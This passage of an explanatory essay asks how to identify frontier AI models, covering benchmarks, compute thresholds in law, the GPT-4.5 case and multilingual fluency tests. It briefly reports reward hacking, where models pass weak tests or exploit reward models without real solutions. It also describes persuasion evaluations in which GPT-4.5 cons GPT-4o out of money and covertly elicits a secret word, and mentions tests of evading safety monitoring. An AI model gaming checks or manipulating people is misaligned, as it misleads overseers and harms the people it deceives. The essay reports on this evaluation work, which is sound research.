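# Reasoning, Long Tasks and Language Fluency as Markers of Frontier AI

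## How language models are built and tested

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools that write software, translate documents or work through mathematical problems. Developers build a model in two broad stages, first fitting it to a huge body of text and then training it further on particular kinds of task. Language fluency, meaning natural and correct text that keeps its meaning, comes mostly from the first stage. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from the second. Many models that are far from the best still write well, so identifying a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) requires carefully chosen tests.

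### Pretraining and where fluency comes from

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

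After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is far more often "are" than "is", and a model that assigns probabilities accordingly receives a smaller penalty in training. Agreement, word order and idiom matter in every sentence of the training text, whereas any one fact may appear only a handful of times. False sentences in that text count as much as true ones when the penalty is calculated.

Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a 2023 contest in which teams trained models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers scored the entries on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and counts how often a model finds the grammatical one more probable. The best model within the limit scored 0.86. Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.84, and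 people did only about 3% better than the best entry. The winning entry trained on only 10 million words scored 0.80. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) also finds that the gap in scores between the two text limits is smaller than one might expect, but adds that researchers dispute whether a model's probabilities can be compared with human judgements of grammar.

Other abilities take longer to appear. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, considered testing such small models by prompting them with a task, without worked examples or extra training on it, but dropped the idea because the mechanisms for learning from a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Knowledge of the world also keeps growing after grammar has levelled off. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, trained five Romanian models, from 160 million to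 6 billion parameters, on the same 131 billion tokens. On 100 grammar items, the average margin by which a model preferred the correct form rose from 1.47 in the smallest model to 1.71 at 1.5 billion parameters, then to only 1.77 and 1.78 in the two largest. (A margin of 1.78 means the correct form gets about six times the probability, per token, of the wrong one.) On 1,000 questions from the Romanian *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, where guessing earns 25%, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 51.6% and then to 65.0%. Rotaru trained each size only once and the grammar test is short, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference between the two curves is large.

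### Training on answers that a program can check

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They use worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, which is a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

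*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives an unusually open account of training with a checker. The checker compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran its code for programming problems against test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm calculated a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and only correctness is rewarded, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model learns nothing from a question on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail. The paper reports that after 10,400 rounds of training, accuracy on a 2024 American competition exam in mathematics had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's answers had grown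 much longer, with steps that checked and revised earlier ones.

The same training left that model, R1-Zero, weak at writing. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, which made its output hard to read. To fix these problems, DeepSeek added conversational examples, a reward model for general requests, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

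Training often uses mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this is possible: symbolic mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner. Even in these fields, a model can pass the check without solving the problem, for instance when the tests for a piece of code are weak. Essays have no such check, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models trained on open-ended writing without a checker tend to produce fluent but poor text.

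Training with a reward model can improve reasoning as well as conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of one small model, each trained on 5,000 prompts, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. A checker on mathematics problems raised the score on a set of 500 such problems from 71.6% to 79.8%, and a reward model on ordinary chat prompts raised it to 79.2%. On a programming test, the checker-trained copy scored 82.9% and the chat-trained copy 82.3%. The difference was much larger in open-ended conversation, where the chat-trained copy had a win rate of 61.2% on one benchmark and the checker-trained copy 29.9%. Another language model judged those contests, so the size of the gap depends on the judge, though a second benchmark gave the same order.

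Checkers remain reliable over much longer training than reward models do, which is probably why laboratories still use them. Each of these runs used about 61,000 attempts, while R1-Zero's used more than five million. Over long runs, models tend to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly. For that reason, DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning training and used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

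OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5, then its largest model, as the product of more pretraining, with broader knowledge and better writing. OpenAI also said the model was "not a frontier model", because it scored below the company's smaller reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Users of GPT-5.2, by contrast, complained that its prose was hard to read. Chief executive Sam Altman answered in January 2026 that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had neglected writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

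### Reasoning models, agents and scaffolds

Developers train a reasoning model, such as R1-Zero, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps take extra computing time on every question. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and justified this at length in good English. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and settled on the coffee bean.

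An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many actions to reach a goal. The software around it is called the scaffold. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Some scaffolds also store notes or give access to a web browser. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, which complicates testing. OpenAI treats its GPT-4.5 results as lower bounds because a better scaffold or longer runs might have revealed more capability.

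### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, while 13% used human ratings. Testing, like training, is therefore biased towards tasks whose answers a program can check, since the same kind of program can score a test or supply a reward.

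Benchmarks wear out. When the best models all score about the same, near the top of what anyone achieves, the benchmark no longer separates them and researchers call it saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the standard error SE, the size of difference that chance alone would often produce:

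R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap between the scores becomes small relative to SE. If the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 89% on a benchmark of 1,600 questions, SE is 0.065, R is 0.46 and the index is 0.81, which counts as high. With scores of 80% and 55%, the index would be 0.002. In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Larger tests were less saturated, but keeping the test questions private made no clear difference.

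Several leading models passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and makers of newer models often leave it out of their reports, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The paper adds that a company may also omit a score because of cost or marketing. One remedy is to pool many tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken more than one.

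### Reading a rank correlation

To find out whether two tests pick out the same models, researchers often compare the order in which each test places them. Here are five invented models on two invented tests:

| Model | Mathematics score | Rank | Coding score | Rank | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 68 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
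| D | 55 | 4 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means the order is reversed.

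With five models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher about once in fifteen tries. The top two models, A and B, also change places despite the high correlation, so a test can rank a wide field of models quite well and still be useless for telling the best two apart. Ranks also ignore distances. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their index with n in place of √n, the order of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (ρ = 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category of saturation. The invented benchmark with scores of 92% and 89% would drop from "high" to "very low". Their ranking of benchmarks therefore depends less on the choice between n and √n than their count of 29 does.

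### What a marker has to do

A marker is a property or test score that people use to tell frontier models from the rest. A saturated benchmark is not a useful marker because it does not separate the leading models from the others. Grammar is also a poor marker. Rotaru's test hardly distinguished between two small models, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 6 billion.

A benchmark must also measure the ability it is named for, a quality known as construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. A mathematics test may partly measure reading comprehension, the ability to follow a required answer format, or memory of questions in the training text. About half of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with evidence that they measured what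 they were meant to measure.

Finally, a marker should predict something that matters outside the test, such as success at real work. Bean and colleagues point out that competition problems written for people without calculators use easy numbers, so a good score would not predict performance on awkward ones. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

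The difference between fluency and correctness is easiest to see in a proof. Suppose two models are asked to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One writes, "The expression takes the values 0, 6, 24 and 60, each a multiple of six; since it follows the same cubic law throughout, the property extends naturally to every n." The other writes, "Is (n−1)n(n+1). Three in a row. One even, one divides by 3. So 6 goes in. Done." The first answer reads better but is not a proof, because it checks four cases and never justifies extending the result to the rest. The second is a complete proof despite its clumsy wording, but a test that scored only style would rate it lower.

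Results on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, suggest that the quality of a language model's prose is a poor guide to the quality of its mathematics. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a comment in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis described the proofs of all earlier language models as smooth and elegant, "whether correct or incorrect". Most of the sentences in the proofs by OpenAI's new experimental model were not grammatically complete, as a reader remarked under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, and another reader found one of the proofs impenetrable. Three former olympiad winners nevertheless gave the model's work 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Google's entry also scored 35, and the contest's president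 called its proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

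## What makes a model a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence, but people judge this in four ways. Legislators mostly go by the amount of computation used in training. Researchers who track progress compare general test scores. Safety teams at the laboratories look for abilities that could do serious harm, and companies announcing a model often point to something no earlier model could do. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did in February 2025.

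Laboratories also use "frontier" simply to describe their best products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) opens by describing Claude Opus 4.6 as a frontier model with strengths in software engineering, agentic tasks, reasoning over long texts, and knowledge work such as financial analysis. The only listed strength that concerns writing is "document creation".

### Training compute and the law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. It suits lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A laptop would need about 30 million years to carry out 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so 10²⁶ would take about 3 million years.

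California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition includes no test of ability, so a model that performs poorly can qualify while a more capable one trained with less computation does not.

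The European Union's AI Act starts from capability instead. It places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, creates only a presumption that a model belongs in this category, whereas exceeding California's figure settles the question. According to the European Commission, the developer must notify it within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties, such as reporting incidents and testing for dangerous behaviour, end when it informs the developer of its decision. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, on its own initiative or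 after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The EU considers language when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, a step that comes before deciding whether it carries systemic risk and has a much lower compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from a written prompt. The Commission says it includes language because models trained to generate it can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and because no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

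The guidelines treat language as a type of output, count computer code as text, and do not grade the quality of the prose. A model that can generate language but do little else does not qualify. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech, which falls outside the category. Another example is a model that makes sound effects and can produce speech, but the speech becomes inconsistent within a short conversation. It also falls outside if sound effects are all it does competently. At 10²⁵ operations the rule about language no longer matters, because the question becomes whether the model matches the most advanced models. The Commission thus treats language as a sign that a model can do many things, not that it does them better than other models.

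The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and adds that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

### Why compute and capability have come apart

Training compute affects what a finished model can do in two steps. First, more compute lets a model predict text better, which developers measure as pretraining loss, the average of the penalty −log p on text that the model did not see in training. Reinforcement learning and other later training then turn this text predictor into a model that solves problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence that both steps have become less predictable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss.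 Under the proposal, no laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed legal threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that gains in algorithmic efficiency have been larger than earlier studies found, though broadly consistent with them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts compute as California does, the state's definition of a frontier model leaves out some of the strongest models of the year.

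Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between loss and capability, because it improves a model after the point at which developers measure the loss. Kaplan set the losses that OpenAI had published beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pooled benchmark score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives these figures:

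| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40.5%, and GPT-4.5's loss corresponds to about 41.6%. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss roughly indicates the minimum a model will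 be able to do but gives very little information about its maximum ability.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it is contesting a rival's proposal with an index it computes itself. But the loss figures come from OpenAI, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too wide for small errors in the index to explain. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

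### General scores, dangerous abilities and firsts

According to Faisal, Kaplan proposed three measures instead of a single cap on loss: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Many researchers already use a general capability score, the first of these measures, to judge who leads. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* pools tests much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, to compare models that were never given the same tests. This matters because most benchmarks saturate within months or years.

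A general score makes "frontier" a relative term, because a model that leads one year can trail the next without having changed. Uncertainty in the scores can also make it unclear which model leads. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival two points lower might have been its equal. The same page reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup came at about the time reasoning models appeared.

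A frontier model can instead be defined by an absolute threshold, based on dangerous abilities. Many leading developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices attempt a central part of such an attack in a harmless simulation, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. Laboratories also track abilities relevant to cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, examined the conclusions on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic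 Risk Report*, by August Anthropic was testing whether its models could substitute for its own researchers, and the score had risen from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 62.8% for an unreleased model. The most capable model may therefore be unavailable to anyone outside a laboratory.

The last criterion is doing something that no earlier model could. Claude Mythos Preview met it in 2026 on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. It is easy to recognise when a model is the first to do something, but hard to base a definition on it, because a second model that completes the same range is just as able but does nothing new.

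### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and whether it counted as a frontier model depended on which of the four criteria was used. It had a strong claim by training compute because it was the company's largest model. Internal testers found it "warm, intuitive, and natural", and good at creative writing and design. Yet OpenAI described it as "not a frontier model" in the system card, the document reporting its safety tests. An earlier part of the same card had the heading "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning" (unsupervised learning is another name for pretraining).

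OpenAI justified the description by citing the model's weaker results on tests of dangerous capabilities and its lack of "net-new" abilities compared with the company's reasoning models. The largest gaps were in programming and tool use. GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of a set of real software bugs, while deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and compiles reports, fixed 68%. On tasks such as setting up a server on a remote machine, GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research 78%. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability, and judged its general performance to be between that of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. GPT-4.5 solved only 2% of professional-level hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each.

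Other results were closer. GPT-4.5 and deep research both scored 72% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On a set of machine-learning competitions, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research each won a medal 11% of the time.

GPT-4.5 ranked first in persuasion, which OpenAI then counted as a dangerous ability. In one test, it played a con artist trying to talk GPT-4o into giving away part of an imaginary $100. It got money in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, by asking for modest sums such as two or three dollars. Deep research asked for more and raised more money in total. In another test, a model had to make GPT-4o say a secret word without arousing its suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's overall risk as medium, the highest rating at which its rules allowed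 release, according to its *GPT-4.5 system card*.

OpenAI then removed the sentence containing the words "not a frontier model" from the card linked in its launch announcement, as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out. The newsletter, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that GPT-4.5 plainly was a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had ever been able to test, though its release was not exciting.

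The philosopher Toby Ord also drew attention to the line. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that the wording mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models, so by choosing which models to call frontier, the company could decide when those commitments applied. He asked OpenAI to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to automatically treat any future model that used more compute than its predecessors as one.

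A rule based on the size of the pretraining run would be hard to evade and would work well as one trigger among several, but it would be a poor definition by itself. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after GPT-4.5, used less pretraining compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer, so the rule would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed its successor.

### The argument in five premises

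OpenAI's deleted sentence depended on the unstated claim that a model can write better than its rivals and still not be at the frontier if it trails them in reasoning and tool use. For models among the most capable at a given time, the argument for that claim has five premises.

1. A marker must separate the leading models from the rest.
2. Language fluency no longer does so.
3. Scores on multi-step reasoning and on long tasks do.
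4. Those scores measure something distinct from fluency.
5. Those scores predict the effects for which governments and laboratories single out frontier models.

If all five premises are true, reasoning and long-task scores, but not fluency, mark a frontier model. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to make the scores useful for sorting models. If premise 4 were false, the scores might only measure fluency with harder tests, and if premise 5 were false, differences in scores would not matter outside the tests.

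A regulator worried about biological weapons could reject premise 1. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous however many other models can do the same, so the regulator could still learn what they need from a saturated test, one that every leading model passes. This objection is sound for safety frameworks, which set absolute thresholds. It is weaker for the EU's category, which compares a model with the most advanced of its day, and for anyone who wants to know which models lead.

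Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the most direct reason to doubt premise 2. Pachocki argues that how well a pretrained model predicts text remains the best guide to its general intelligence, and pretraining is also what makes models fluent. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out intermediate steps, and a model at about 0.76 began producing important new results in mathematics. Loss is also falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

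OpenAI measured those losses on its own code, however, so they show how well a model predicts programs. Improvements in ordinary prose are much harder to see. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran polls comparing GPT-4.5's writing with GPT-4o's, most voters preferred GPT-4o, the smaller and older model, Interconnects reports. But human testers had preferred GPT-4.5's answers to professional questions 63% of the time, according to thezvi. Leading models may still differ in fluency, but if so, the difference is small enough that readers disagree about which model is better.

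Premise 3 is weakened when models reach the top of the tests, as they already have on many benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November 2026, METR was reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A test with a ceiling can still separate a model that reaches it from one that fails after an hour, but it can't rank two models that both reach it, and those are often the ones people most want to compare. Test makers can write longer and harder tasks, so the premise depends on them keeping up with the models.

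Pachocki's view counts against premise 4. He holds that a pretrained model already contains its later abilities in latent form, and that reinforcement learning draws them out. Fluency and reasoning would then be earlier and later products of the same progress, and a model's scores on the two should rise together. But even according to the essay, writing out intermediate steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows the same effect in numbers. On OpenAI's chart, the loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thezvi infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned to solve competition mathematics while writing poorly. These cases show that training can raise one ability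 without the other, but not that the usual tests measure the two separately, since a mathematics problem written in words also tests reading.

GPT-4.5 is the first objection to premise 5. It trailed in reasoning but came first in persuasion, which OpenAI then tracked as a danger, so a regulator who looked only at reasoning scores would have missed that danger. OpenAI doubted how much its persuasion tests meant, because real influence campaigns also depend on personalised messages, wide distribution and repeated contact. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Premise 5 is easier to defend if persuasion is excluded, so its truth depends partly on which harms the laboratories choose to count.

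## Language fluency and the tests that claim to measure it

Language fluency is the ability to understand and produce natural, linguistically correct text that keeps its meaning, whether or not the content is right. According to Premise 2, this ability no longer separates the leading models from the rest, which is closer to the truth for major languages than for languages with little training text. How well the premise holds also depends on the test, because some of the best-known "multilingual" benchmarks mostly measure mathematics or general knowledge.

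### Formal and functional competence

Cognitive scientists often distinguish knowing a language from using it to think and act. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) call knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns formal competence, and the ability to understand and use language in the world functional competence. "She put the ice cream in the oven so that it would stay frozen" is grammatical, but a writer who knew what ovens do would not say it. Formal competence ranges from word structure to grammar and word meanings, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), while functional competence may draw on abilities outside language.

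The evidence for the distinction comes from the human brain, where the two kinds of competence rely on different neural mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage, may have limited formal competence and still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate circuits in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately in children, and that language may shape thinking in ways that tests on people with aphasia miss. This objection weakens the claim about human minds more than it weakens the use of the distinction to sort test questions. The brain evidence is also of little use for understanding language models, since a single network could use the same parameters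 for both kinds of competence.

In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had surprisingly good formal competence but "spotty" functional competence, which often required special training or a connection to other software. Developers have since provided both, through reinforcement learning and agents that use tools.

Fluency, as defined here, is slightly broader than formal competence. For example, a model has to recognise the sarcasm in a text message to keep its tone in translation. Fluency does not include finding the right answer to a question, which belongs to functional competence. The boundary between the two is blurred, and some of the hardest translation tests fall on it.

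Fluency in one language does not guarantee fluency in another. A model learns a language mainly from text in that language, and far less digital text exists in Quechua or Amharic than in French. A model may also read a language better than it writes it. A multiple-choice exam in Amharic tests whether the model understands the questions, but not how well it writes Amharic, because it only has to answer with a letter.

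### Prediction, grammar and user votes

The most direct test of fluency is next-token prediction, the task used in pretraining. Researchers often convert the average loss on this task into perplexity by raising *e* to that power. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of 2.47, as if the model were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens for each prediction. But perplexity does not isolate fluency, since predicting the word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" also requires factual knowledge.

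Grammar tests such as BLiMP come closer to measuring formal competence alone, but they are too easy to be useful for ranking leading models. A model trained on at most 100 million words did as well on BLiMP as Llama 2.

People can also judge the text directly. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A user writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the more helpful one, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The votes produce an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

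1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 20-point lead predicts that the higher-rated model will win about 53% of the votes. Even after 1,200 direct votes between the two models, a 53% share would be only about two standard errors above an even split.

LMArena collects judgements from real users on their own questions, in several languages. But voters choose the more helpful reply, so a vote may reflect accuracy or tone as much as fluency.

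### Scoring translations

A translation can be checked against its source text, which fixes what the output should mean. The main contest is the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Older automatic metrics score a translation by how closely it matches a human one, called the reference, so the scores depend on the reference's quality. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems against clean references and again against deliberately damaged ones. Five of the seven kinds of damage hardly changed the ranking, but swapping names in the references made two common metrics reverse the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

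A more informative method weights errors by severity. A common version of MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) deducts 1 point for a minor error such as an awkward phrase, 5 for a major error that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical error such as an invented statement. If a perfect translation scores 100, a passage with two major errors and four minor ones scores 86. A passage with only one error, a critical one, scores 75, below the usual pass mark of 80.

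Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks a model agrees with human markers as well as they agree with each other. Both kinds of agreement varied considerably between languages and subjects, and according to the paper they were low enough that human and automatic marking both need to become more reliable.

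Round-trip translation tests a model without a reference translation. The model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a judge can compare the two English texts without knowing the other language. The technique goes back to at least 1970. Early translation software could score well by copying words unchanged, and critics also pointed out that a clumsy intermediate translation might still come back as good English.

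### Translated exams and round trips

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, asked whether the multilingual scores that developers report measure language at all. One popular benchmark, MT-AIME24, consists of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition translated into other languages. Another, INCLUDE, consists of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, including questions for driving licences, that local sources wrote in each language. Global-MMLU also uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, and its makers tried to correct for cultural bias.

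The study compared six versions of three open models from China: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps). The researchers chose models of similar standing because larger models tend to do better at everything, which would make scores on unrelated tests appear correlated. They compared the models' scores with their LMArena ratings and their scores on an English test of the same skill. For round-trip translation, they measured the share of passages that scored at least 80 on MQM after being translated from English into one of seven major languages and back.

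| Test | Rank correlation with LMArena ratings | Rank correlation with the matching English test |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 (translated mathematics) | −0.09 | 0.94 (AIME25) |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | −0.26 | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro) |
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 | not applicable |

The models thus ranked much the same on the two multilingual exams as on English exams, but users ranked them differently. Thinking raised scores on MT-AIME24 by more than 20 percentage points, but the thinking versions did no better with LMArena's voters and often did worse.

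The researchers also sorted by hand every error that the thinking version of Qwen3-235B made across 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, most were errors in logic or arithmetic, and in French, Russian and Thai the model had understood every question it got wrong. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors, which made up more than 96% of the total in Bengali and Chinese. Four other models produced similar results. Misunderstandings of the question rarely made up more than 25% of their errors on MT-AIME24 or 10% on INCLUDE.

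Most of the models also reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers take this as further evidence that the exams do not test multilingual reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, however, Qwen3-235B reasoned entirely in the language of the question on INCLUDE, and MiMo-V2-Flash did so between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the language.

The error analysis is stronger evidence than the correlations because it does not depend on LMArena, but its result has two possible explanations. The exams may never have tested language much, or they may have tested it until models learned to read the questions reliably, leaving only mistakes in mathematics and knowledge. Either way, a higher MT-AIME24 score from a current model is poor evidence that the model has become better at French.

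### How far to trust the correlations

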